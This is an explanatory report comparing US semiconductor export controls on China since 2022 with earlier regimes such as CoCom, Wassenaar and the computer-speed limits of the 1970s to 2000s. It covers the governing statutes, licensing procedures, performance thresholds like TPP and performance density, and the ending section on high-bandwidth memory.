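# How strict US semiconductor export controls on China are compared with earlier export control regimes

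## What export controls do, and which regimes are compared

Export controls are laws that ban the sale of certain goods, software and know-how to foreign buyers, or allow it only with government permission. Governments use them mainly to keep rivals from getting weapons or the means to make them. The hard cases are dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, the same computer can forecast the weather or help design a missile. Since October 2022, the United States has used its dual-use controls to limit China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them.

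Observers disagree about how strict these controls are. The scholarly article *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes press accounts describing China's chip industry as "hobbled", as well as Marco Rubio, then a US senator, who called the controls "porous and ineffective". Earlier controls can be used for comparison, since the United States has restricted technology sales to communist states, including China, in some form since 1949.

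### From the item to the penalty

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the American rules on dual-use exports. According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, an exporter's duties depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

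An American company with an order for AI chips from a data centre in Shanghai first classifies the chip by finding its entry on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of items by technical description. Each entry has a code, and the most powerful AI chips fall under 3A090. An item that comes under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but has no entry of its own gets the code EAR99. Most entries give a reason for control, such as national security, and the company looks up that reason on a chart of countries. An X in the cell for the destination country means that the company needs an export licence, which is government permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer, place or use. Powerful AI chips bound for Shanghai need a licence. Most American commercial exports do not, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Classification*.

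An export may also need a licence because of its buyer or use, even when the item alone would not require one. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, and it restricts certain uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) warns exporters that even a low-technology consumer good may need a licence, depending on the buyer. The EAR also cover some foreign-made goods. A product may fall under them because it contains more than the small share of controlled US content allowed by the de minimis rule, or because its maker used US technology, software or equipment (the foreign direct product rule).

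Sometimes a standing exception lets the company ship without applying for a license. Otherwise it applies to BIS. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) describes how applications are reviewed. BIS has nine days to act on an application or refer it to other departments. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application, and a reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If it misses the deadline, it is treated as having no objection. Departments that disagree can appeal through three levels of committee and finally to the President. All steps before an appeal to the President should be finished within 90 days, although time spent on some steps doesn't count.

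Officials decide licence applications under a licence policy, a standing instruction for that kind of item and buyer. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows strong reason to approve, so approval is possible but unlikely. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved a class of chips that includes Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions, for exports from the United States to China. Exporters still need a licence. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a realistic chance of approval.

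A person who breaks the rules risks up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose its own fines of up to $374,474 per violation (the 2025 figure) or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. For a trading company, losing export privileges may be worse, because it shuts the company out of every transaction under the EAR and makes it unlawful for anyone else to join it in one.

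### Chips, the machines that make them, and two yardsticks

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries tiny electrical switches called transistors, and advanced chips have billions of them. Logic chips do calculations, and memory chips store data. Officials mostly use "advanced" to mean the chips that artificial intelligence and supercomputers need. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for Congress, lists graphics processing units (GPUs), which run many calculations at once, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds data quickly to AI chips, as advanced chips.

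Factories build chips in layers. Deposition machines lay down thin films, lithography machines use light to print the circuit pattern, and etching machines cut the pattern into the film. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography. Older deep ultraviolet machines can come closer to those patterns by printing a single layer in several passes, but this is slower and produces more faulty chips. Equipment matters to a control regime because a buyer who gets the machines, rather than just chips, can keep making more chips for years.

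Regulators need numbers that an exporter can check, and they have relied mostly on two. One is feature size, in nanometres (billionths of a metre). Smaller transistors fit more computing into the same area and use less energy for each operation, so feature size is a fair guide to how good a factory is. Trade names such as "7 nm" no longer match any measurable length on the chip, but they still rank factories in roughly the right order. BIS has used them to set legal limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS guidance for SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker, restricts technology below 10 nm and requires no licence at 14 nm and above.

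The other number is computing speed, which suits a finished chip better because it describes what the buyer can do with it. Since 2023 BIS has used total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations the chip does per second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 8,000, as does one that does 500 trillion on 16-bit numbers. To qualify for the easier review of January 2026, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and meet a separate limit on how fast it can exchange data with its memory.

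Any such limit gives companies a reason to design products that fall just below it, as Nvidia and AMD have both done for the Chinese market. A limit that covers only the world's best computers today may also cover ordinary office computers in ten years if nobody revises it.

### Five regimes, 1949 to 2026

**The embargo on China, 1950 to 1971.** The United States cut off nearly all trade with the People's Republic of China after the two countries went to war in Korea. Its allies restricted trade less, but in 1952 they set up ChinCom, the China Committee, to coordinate their restrictions. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry describe ChinCom as much stricter and more punitive than the arrangement for the Soviet Union. The extra restrictions on China became known as the China differential.

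The Coordinating Committee (CoCom), which operated from 1949 to 1994, brought together the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Delegates met in Paris to agree on lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. Members regarded the arrangement as a gentlemen's agreement, with no treaty behind it. The lists covered computers, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and, in the early years, even typewriters. A government that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others for an exception. Fergusson and colleagues note that US controls had long been tighter than CoCom's, so a comparison with "the Cold War" has to specify whether it refers to US or CoCom controls.

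**Wassenaar and national licensing, from 1996.** The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, has 42 participating countries, including Russia. They share a control list, but they name no target country, and none can veto another's sales. Each government therefore decided how to treat China. The United States applied a presumption of denial to license applications for listed national-security items that would contribute directly and significantly to China's military. The Congressional Research Service (2020) still recorded this policy at the end of the period. Much trade fell outside the policy, and before 2018 American firms throughout the semiconductor supply chain sold to China.

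**Measures against named firms, 2018 to 2022.** The first Trump administration targeted individual companies. It barred the telecoms firm ZTE from buying American products because ZTE had violated US sanctions on Iran and North Korea. It put Huawei, China's largest telecoms equipment maker, and the chipmaker SMIC on the Entity List. In 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to companies anywhere that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. The Entity List predated these measures, and BIS had added a Chinese military university to it in 2015, but the new targets were large commercial companies.

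The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dates the first **country-wide chip controls** on China to 7 October 2022. The most capable chips now needed a licence even if the Chinese buyer was not listed and had no military ties. BIS revised the chip thresholds in October 2023 and extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking equipment in December 2024.

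Policy has been less steady since then. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. Four months later BIS, by then under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to firms at least 50% owned by listed parties (the Affiliates Rule). It suspended that change in November and has now extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The easing for H200-class chips followed in January 2026. On 19 November 2026 a rule took effect covering computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the years since 2022 as a clear expansion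 of controls, "albeit in fits and starts".

### Six measures of strictness

A regime can be tight in one respect and slack in another, so it helps to take strictness apart.

| Measure | What it covers | What makes a regime stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Range of items | The kinds of goods, software and know-how that need a licence | A longer list |
| Height of the technical threshold | How capable an item must be before it needs a licence | A lower line, relative to what is on the market at the time |
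| Buyers covered | The recipients for whom an exporter needs a licence | Every buyer in a country, and its companies' branches elsewhere |
| Licence policy | How officials treat applications | A presumption of denial, or an outright ban |
| Reach outside the United States | The foreign sellers and foreign-made goods under American rules | Control over resale and over goods made with US tools |
| Enforcement | The odds that officials catch a violator, and the penalty | More inspections, more cases, heavier punishment |

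A lower technical threshold makes controls stricter because it covers less advanced goods. In the 1980s, for example, the US Defense Department insisted on keeping controls on personal computers that were sold in ordinary shops. Controls can also depend on where the buyer is headquartered, as well as where the goods are going. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a Chinese company's foreign branch, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). Some controls also cover resale from one foreign country to another. Galeev and Sastry count 17 member states in CoCom and find that only the United States controlled such resale of its goods.

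One country's export controls can be stricter than another's by one measure and looser by a second, so deciding which country is stricter overall requires deciding which goods matter most. Suppose one country controls ten items and refuses 95% of applications, while another controls a thousand items and approves 90%. A buyer who wants one of the first country's ten items will almost certainly be refused. A buyer who wants an ordinary machine tool can get it from the first country without any paperwork, but must apply to the second, wait and risk refusal.

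In the 1970s, CoCom had long lists of controlled goods, and during the thaw in relations with Moscow it granted thousands of exceptions each year. The Biden administration said it wanted severe limits on a few technologies and open trade in the rest, an approach its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described as a "high fence" around a "small yard". *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the range of restricted technologies has been growing ever since, much as CoCom's did.

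### Paper, practice and effect

A lawyer can work out most of a regime's strictness on paper by reading its rules. Strictness in practice depends on what officials and traders do, including which licences and exceptions officials grant and how much smuggling they miss. A regime's effect is what the controls prevented the target from building or doing, or delayed.

Export controls can be much looser in practice than on paper. BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, when both were on the Entity List. Actual shipments may have been much smaller, since a licence only sets a ceiling on sales. The number of refusals can also be misleading. If a presumption of denial keeps companies from applying at all, as BIS's own forecast for the H200 implies, a very strict policy may produce few refusals.

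American sales of chipmaking equipment to China fell by almost two fifths, from $6.8 billion in 2021, before the country-wide controls, to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to census data that the Congressional Research Service cites. That is much less than an embargo would cause. The data leave out American equipment that reached China through third countries, and they do not show what Chinese factories were able to make with the machines they had.

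The effect of an export control regime is the hardest thing to establish, as CoCom shows. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. But the Soviet economy was bad at absorbing foreign technology, so some of that lag would have existed without controls. The verdict also depends on the goal. *Hard Then, Harder Now* counts CoCom a clear failure if the aim was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, and a plausible contributor if the aim was to keep the West ahead. Galeev and Sastry conclude that it worked "for all intents and purposes", even though they regard enforcement as its great weakness. Both can be true, because a poorly enforced embargo can still slow a country that makes poor use of the technology it obtains. China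 today is far better than the Soviet Union was at using foreign technology, so it is unclear whether such an embargo would slow it as much.

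## The laws behind the controls

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade with foreign countries. A President who wants to restrict exports in peacetime therefore needs a law that delegates some of that power, and Congress has passed four comprehensive laws of this kind for dual-use goods since 1949. The first three had expiry dates. When the third lapsed, Presidents used emergency powers to keep its rules in force.

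| Authority | In force | Grounds for control | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Act of 1949 | 1949–1969 | National security, foreign policy, short supply | 1951, then seven renewals |
| Export Administration Act of 1969 | 1969–1979 | The same three | Renewed in 1972, 1974 and 1977; ended 30 September 1979 |
| Export Administration Act of 1979 | 1979–2001, with gaps | The same three | First set for 30 September 1983; last extension ended 20 August 2001 |
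| Emergency orders | 1994–2000 and 2001–2018, with shorter spells before | Those of the lapsed 1979 Act | None while the declared emergency continues |
| Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) | Since August 2018 | National security, foreign policy | None |

Short-supply controls keep scarce goods at home and hold down prices. They were the main kind of export control just after the Second World War, when ruined economies in Europe and East Asia were competing for American goods. Congress left them out of ECRA.

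### Broad powers, 1949 to 1969

In the official volume of statutes, the 1949 Act takes up three pages, the 1979 Act 34 and ECRA 30 (Casey 2023, *Export Controls—International Coordination*). The 1949 Act let the President prohibit or curtail the export of "any articles, materials, or supplies", as well as technical data, and write the rules for doing so. It did not require the President to consider whether a Soviet buyer could get the same goods from another supplier.

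*Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, says the Act made exporting a privilege rather than a right. Officials used it to block exports of economic as well as military value. Congress endorsed that practice in 1962 by telling them to refuse exports that would add significantly to a hostile nation's "military or economic potential".

The expiry date was the main check, but it had little effect for twenty years because Congress renewed the Act seven times, largely without amendment. Presidents could also be lenient. The Battle Act of 1951 called for ending American aid to countries that knowingly sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, but no President ever cut off aid under it, and several used its waiver to allow European sales.

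### Congress adds conditions, 1969 to 1979

By the late 1960s, European and Japanese firms were selling communist countries much of what American firms could not. In the 1969 Act, Congress removed the language of economic warfare and told the executive to encourage trade. National security controls could now cover only goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential in a way that would harm American security. Exporters gained the right to learn why officials had refused or delayed a licence. Congress had to receive a report whenever the President kept a control for security reasons on an item that foreign firms also sold.

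Two and a half years later, a House committee found that officials still had not made the required review of the control lists. The United States then controlled 461 classes of goods on its own, on top of the 495 it controlled jointly with its CoCom allies. In 1972 Congress ordered the Commerce Department to drop the American-only controls on goods freely available abroad, unless security required them. It also provided for advisory committees with industry members, and the department set up one for semiconductors and another for the machines that make and test them. By 1979 the United States controlled 38 items alone, on a list of about 200 entries.

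The 1974 amendments, by contrast, gave the Secretary of Defense the right to review any proposed export to a communist country and to recommend refusal. If the President overruled the Secretary, Congress had 30 days to reverse the decision by majority vote. No other provision in these laws gave Congress such a direct say in individual sales. The 1979 Act kept the Defense review but required the President only to send Congress a statement of the decision and the Secretary's recommendation.

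The 1979 Act's most elaborate check concerned foreign availability, meaning whether the target country could buy a comparable item from a non-American seller. Suppose an American company needed a licence to sell a chip-testing machine to Moscow, and a Japanese company was offering one just as good. The Commerce Secretary had to decide, on reliable evidence and not just the exporter's word, whether Soviet buyers could in fact get enough machines of good enough quality to make the American control ineffective. If they could, the Secretary could no longer require a licence.

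The President could keep the control anyway by finding that removing it would harm national security. The Secretary then had to publish the reasons and an estimate of the economic cost, and the President had to open talks with the foreign government to end the rival supply. An industry advisory committee could also require the Secretary to investigate by certifying, with documents, that an item was available abroad.

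The Act also required officials to review controls imposed only by the United States every year and those agreed with other countries every three years. If an application passed its legal deadline, the company could petition the department and then ask a federal court to order compliance. But Congress exempted most actions under the Act from normal rulemaking procedures and the usual court review. It stated only its intent that, where practicable, officials would publish new controls as proposals and take comments before adopting them.

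### Running a lapsed law on emergency powers

Congress let the 1979 Act expire several times because it could not agree on a replacement. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* traces these lapses. From 1989 to 1994, short extensions alternated with emergency powers, and from August 1994 emergency powers kept the rules in force for six years. In November 2000, Congress revived the Act until 20 August 2001. Emergency powers then kept the controls in force again until ECRA became law almost 17 years later.

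The emergency powers came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a President regulate a wide range of transactions after declaring a national emergency. The order of August 2001 (Federal Register, 2001) instructed officials to keep the provisions of the lapsed Act in full force "to the extent permitted by law". Exporters therefore saw the same lists and forms as before, but the legal footing was weaker. *Export Controls Under IEEPA*, a law review article written after one of the lapses, points out that the lapsed Act had given the system its stability by limiting the Commerce Department's discretion in many ways. Many who wanted a new law, whether looser or tighter, thought that emergency authority left the rules open to challenge in court.

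Congress came closest to passing a new law in September 2001, when the Senate passed a bill by 85 votes to 14. House committees wrote a tougher version, which never reached a vote of the full House. Christoff (2002) compared the two bills in *Export Controls*, testimony for the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. Only the House bill had a presumption of denial for exports that would strengthen a country's military to the detriment of American security. Both bills would have given the Commerce Secretary sole authority to remove controls on an item if it was available abroad or sold on the mass market, and only the President could have reversed the decision.

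### What changed in 2018

Under ECRA, export controls no longer depend on declared emergencies. The law authorises BIS to control exports, resale between foreign countries and transfers within them, and to keep the Entity List. BIS may also take any other action needed to carry out the law, unless another law prohibits it.

The new duties that came with these powers mostly push towards more control. Fergusson and colleagues list a standing process to find "emerging and foundational" technologies that need controls, a review of licence requirements for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and a check on how a proposed export would affect the US defence industry. On rival suppliers, Congress declared that controls work best when other countries join them. This is weaker than the 1979 Act's order to drop licence requirements that foreign sales had made pointless. The law also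 bars BIS from charging fees for considering or issuing licences, which may bear on the government's 2025 deal for a share of some chip sales to China.

### How BIS makes a rule today

Most American agencies have to publish a proposed regulation, take comments from the public and wait before the final version takes effect. ECRA exempts BIS from all three steps. BIS often issues an interim final rule, which is binding from the start, and takes comments afterwards.

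The Affiliates Rule took this form. When the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the rule's suspension in November 2026, it did not consider the comments it had received, leaving them for future rulemakings. It filed the extension four days before the rule was due to take effect again.

BIS can act faster still by writing to a company to say that it now needs a licence for certain sales. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, and competitors may not learn of it unless the company discloses it. In 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, and told suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences for their sales there. It withdrew the software requirement that July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service. No law or published regulation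 had to change for BIS to impose or withdraw the requirement.

Changes to CoCom's lists, which the committee never published, took much longer because every member had to agree. Each government then put the change into its own national law. A single objection could keep an item off the common list, although the United States could still control it alone, as it did with those 461 classes of goods. The speed of BIS today therefore has some precedent in the Cold War, but Washington now acts unilaterally on its most important controls, rather than just on additions to an agreed list.

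### The chip bills of 2025 and 2026

Some members of Congress objected in 2025 to President Trump's bargaining with China over export controls, and several bills would give Congress back some control over these decisions. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate put it into its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law that December.

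Three other bills were pending at the end of January 2026:

- **The Remote Access Security Act** would write control over rented computing into ECRA. The House had passed it.
- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would give Congress 30 days to block a sale of advanced AI chips to China, which would bring back something close to the 1974 check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it.
- **The Chip Security Act**, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a means of verifying their location.

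Any bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends, on 3 January 2027, lapses, and its supporters have to start again.

### Whether the executive has a freer hand now

The best evidence that ECRA gives the President more power than the older laws did is probably that it has no expiry date. Until 2001 the executive had to ask Congress to renew its authority every few years, and Congress used the renewals of 1972, 1974 and 1977 to attach conditions. To change ECRA, Congress has to pass a new law, which the President can veto. If Congress does nothing, the President now keeps the power, whereas under the older laws the power lapsed. Presidents did sometimes continue the controls after a lapse by using emergency powers, but many people thought a court might reject that authority.

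The 1949 Act is the strongest evidence on the other side. It covered any goods, had no test of foreign availability, and was renewed by Congress almost automatically. The 1979 Act also had the same exemption from ordinary rulemaking procedures that BIS has now. The later checks were weaker than they look, because the President could override a finding of foreign availability and officials sometimes ignored their instructions. Christoff reported that in January 2001 the President raised the speed above which computers needed a licence without making the assessment of security effects that the law required. A year later the auditors found that no agency had studied whether China could buy chipmaking equipment elsewhere, or the cumulative effect of American sales of it.

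On this evidence, the claim is wrong about the 1950s and 1960s, when the executive's legal powers were at least as broad as they are now. It is right about the period after 1979, but the difference in powers was smaller in practice than the statutes suggest, because the executive did not always obey the stricter statute.

The executive has gained the most freedom to loosen controls. A CoCom exception for certain highly controlled goods required every other member's consent, and Casey notes that the United States asked for such exceptions more often than any other member. Washington could have ignored a refusal, but it would have lost some standing with allies whose own sales it often vetoed. Allies had no vote when BIS eased its policy on H200-class chips in January 2026.

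## Limits on computers and chips

For about fifty years, an American company's chance of selling a computer to China has depended largely on the computer's speed. US officials have changed how they measure speed four times. Each measure worked for the computers of its time but was inaccurate for the ones that came next.

### From a ban to a speed limit

CoCom first controlled computer sales to communist countries in 1958 (Gong, 2025, *Computers for China*). CoCom's *Coordinating Committee Record of Discussion on Item 1565* (1960) gives the arguments at a December 1959 meeting about which computers to control. The American delegate said that two thirds of American digital computers, by value, were used for military work, and that the Soviet Union's 400 or so must be used in much the same way. The British delegate objected that the American proposal would put business computers under embargo.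 The German delegate noted that it covered every type of computer built in Germany in the previous ten years, and suggested looking at "operating speed" instead. The members failed to agree and kept the old definition, which none of them liked.

None of this mattered much for China at first, because the American embargo banned computers of any speed. Gong reports that as late as October 1968, the US delegation told CoCom that no computer on its list should go to China.

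The speed measure that CoCom members eventually adopted was the processing data rate, roughly the number of bits (binary digits) that a computer's processor handles in a second. Hong Kong, then a British colony, printed the formula in its *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* (1988). For whole-number arithmetic it was:

Processing data rate = (0.85 × bits in an add instruction + 0.15 × bits in a multiply instruction + 0.55 × bits in each number) ÷ (0.85 × time to add + 0.15 × time to multiply)

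The weights are based on the assumption that programs add much more often than they multiply. For example, if a machine uses 32-bit instructions and 32-bit numbers, adds in 0.2 microseconds and multiplies in 1 microsecond, the formula's numerator is 49.6 bits and its denominator is 0.32 microseconds, which gives a rate of 155 million bits per second. A similar formula covered arithmetic with decimals, and the higher of the two results counted.

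In 1974 the White House raised the American limit on computers sold to communist countries from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. The same order, preserved in the CIA file *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), ended the stricter American treatment of China on computers. CoCom moved more slowly, and in March 1975 computers were the only item left in its China differential, the stricter controls it applied to China. A sale below the new limit would go through 28 days after a government submitted it to CoCom, provided that the buyer promised peaceful use and the seller kept visiting the computer. Officials would consider each sale above the limit separately and approve only demonstrably peaceful uses.

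Officials disagreed about how firm such limits were. In 1984 CoCom set a limit of 48 million for the Soviet bloc. According to the news report *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, Defense Department officials called this a "red line", but Commerce Department officials said CoCom had rejected that idea and that the figure only triggered closer scrutiny.

China got better terms than the Soviet bloc. The 1987 US rules allowed approval of computer exports to China at up to 155 million bits per second with 72 million bits of memory (9 megabytes), or up to 100 million bits per second with nearly twice the memory. Tech Monitor, a trade news service, later reported an increase in the limit from 285 million to 550 million for China and from 48 million to 78 million for the Soviet bloc. The higher limit for China allowed exports of most Unix workstations and most of the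 popular VAX computers.

*Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* (Lawrence, 1989) demonstrated a serious flaw in the measure with two hypothetical computers. The first had 16 processors, each running at 88 million bits per second with its own memory. The rules treated each processor separately, so China could have bought the computer. The second had only two of the same processors, but they shared a memory of 80 million bits. The rules added their speeds together, so China could not have bought it.

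### MTOPS and the rising limits of the 1990s

In the early 1990s the United States switched to millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The calculation starts with the number of operations a processor can do in a second and adjusts it for the length of the numbers:

MTOPS = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + bits per number ÷ 96)

The rules counted an operation on 64-bit numbers in full, one on 32-bit numbers as two thirds of an operation, and one on 16-bit numbers as half. They then added up the performance of a computer's processors, usually giving less weight to those after the first.

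Most of the MTOPS figures below come from McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress.

| Date | Limit for China | What happened above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 32 million bits per second | Case-by-case review, peaceful uses only |
| 1987 | 155 million bits per second (100 million with more memory) | No approval under the standard terms |
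| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Licence needed |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Licence needed |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (2,000 for military buyers) | Licence needed |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 MTOPS (6,500 for military buyers) | Licence needed |
| October 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers | Licence needed |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Licence needed |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 MTOPS | Licence needed |
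| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | Licence needed |

The 1992 and 1994 figures defined a supercomputer for sales to most of the world, but exporting slower machines to China could still require a licence.

The last column shows how each limit worked, which matters as much as its level. In the 1970s and 1980s, exporters needed permission even for computers below the limit, and officials would normally grant it only up to that limit. In the 1990s, computers below the limit needed no licence at all. A Cold War limit would therefore have been considerably stricter than an MTOPS limit set at the same level.

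Congress once tightened the controls through a defence law for 1998, which made exporters notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to China, Russia, India and similar destinations. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise the notification level after reporting to Congress and waiting six months, and soon did.

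The limit rose nearly a thousandfold between 1993 and 2002, mainly because ordinary computers were improving so fast. McLoughlin and Fergusson put a typical new desktop in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. If the government had kept its 1996 limits, it would have required licenses to export office computers to China by 2004.

That justifies raising the limit, but the increase of January 2002 went well beyond what was widely available. The President's report to Congress predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available within months. Christoff, reviewing the decision for Congress's auditors, asked the ten companies named in the report and found that only Unisys was making such a server. Some of the others had no plans to make one because there was little software or demand for it. The old limit was also preventing few sales by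 American companies. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, including six for China.

The new limit also lifted controls on computers with clear military uses. A 2001 government study had concluded that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. Christoff calculated that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the US Defense Department's military computing needs. Defense officials told the auditors that they had chosen the limit based on market trends and what the administration thought it could control.

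The State Department's defence was that the limit no longer worked anyway, because a buyer could link many small computers into a large one, which was Lawrence's problem again. But a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 found that a cluster did not match a single powerful machine, and Christoff noted that clusters built by hand were harder to run. Some people still defended MTOPS because they valued having one common standard and saw no clear alternative. But the auditors, a Pentagon advisory board and a Washington think tank had all called for abolishing it. One alternative under discussion was to restrict the equipment that links computers, an idea BIS took up for chips twenty years later.

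The replacement kept the basic approach. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced adjusted peak performance, which the Wassenaar countries had agreed on the previous December:

Adjusted peak performance = the sum, over all processors, of trillions of 64-bit operations per second × a weight

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a row of numbers, and 0.3 for others. The initial limit of 0.75 therefore allowed a machine with non-vector processors to perform 2.5 trillion operations per second. By 2016 the limit had risen to 12.5.

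### The two-part test of October 2022

All these limits applied to whole computers, and by 2003 the United States had largely stopped controlling the processors inside them. That January it removed licence requirements on general-purpose microprocessors for civilian buyers in China, but kept the requirements for military buyers and uses. Adjusted peak performance was also a poor measure of the chips that later trained artificial intelligence, because it counted only 64-bit arithmetic, while AI programs mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's H100, for example, does about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second and 989 trillion 16-bit ones.

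The rule of October 2022 therefore set a new limit for the chips themselves. A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions:

- It could do at least 300 trillion operations per second, counted at 16 bits. Multiplying the two gives 4,800, the number in the rule.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

According to *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the government included the second condition to restrict chips meant for linking together in data centres. Fast chips for single machines, such as game consoles, would remain unrestricted.

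Nvidia's A100 did 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and had a 600-gigabyte link, so it met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, with the same computing speed but a 400-gigabyte link. It also made the H800, a version of the newer and much faster H100 with a slower link. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, the slower links exempted both versions. For about a year, Chinese companies could therefore buy the full computing speed of Nvidia's best chip without a licence, with only slower communication between chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its AI language model, according to the Congressional Research Service.

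### Total processing performance and density, from October 2023

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition but kept the 4,800 limit. It also named the measure total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second times bit length. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. TPP excludes the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for calculations that skip zeros.

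Computing speed alone would have left an obvious way round. A designer could cut one powerful chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and package them together. BIS therefore added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Only area made with reasonably modern transistors counts. The limits combine the two measures:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
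|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Licence, or notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Licence, or notice to BIS |

If Nvidia cut an A100 into three equal parts, each part would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But its density would still be about 6.0, the same as the whole chip's, so the second row of the table would cover it. If Nvidia cut the chip into four, each part would have a TPP of 1,248 and would not be covered, but a buyer would have to join more parts to get the same performance.

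Nvidia's published speeds and chip areas give these results:

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 and H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 |

The A100 scores just above the 2023 rule's main limit, and the H100 and H200 score more than three times the limit. The rule also covers the A800 and H800 because it no longer counts the speed of the link between chips, so they score the same as the A100 and H100.

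Nvidia responded with three more chips for China, each of which fits under a different part of the limits. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold, and a density below 3.2. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,912 and a density of 3.14, just under 3.2. The L2 has a density of about 5.2, which would be too high for a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more, but its TPP is 1,544, so the rule does not cover it. The H20 did not require a licence until the spring of 2025.

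The 2023 rule also covered products that the 2022 rule was meant to exclude, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with a TPP of about 5,285. BIS let exporters of such consumer chips notify it and wait up to 25 days for an answer instead of applying for a licence, much as Congress had done for computers in 1998.

### High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies it with data. Until December 2024, the country-wide rules covered advanced processors but let Chinese companies buy the memory to go with them. Huawei, which designs its own AI chips, got high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from foreign suppliers, mostly Samsung. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate by the analyst Dylan Patel that HBM makes up about half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip.

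The December 2024 rule introduced a measure for memory:

Memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area of the memory stack in square millimetres

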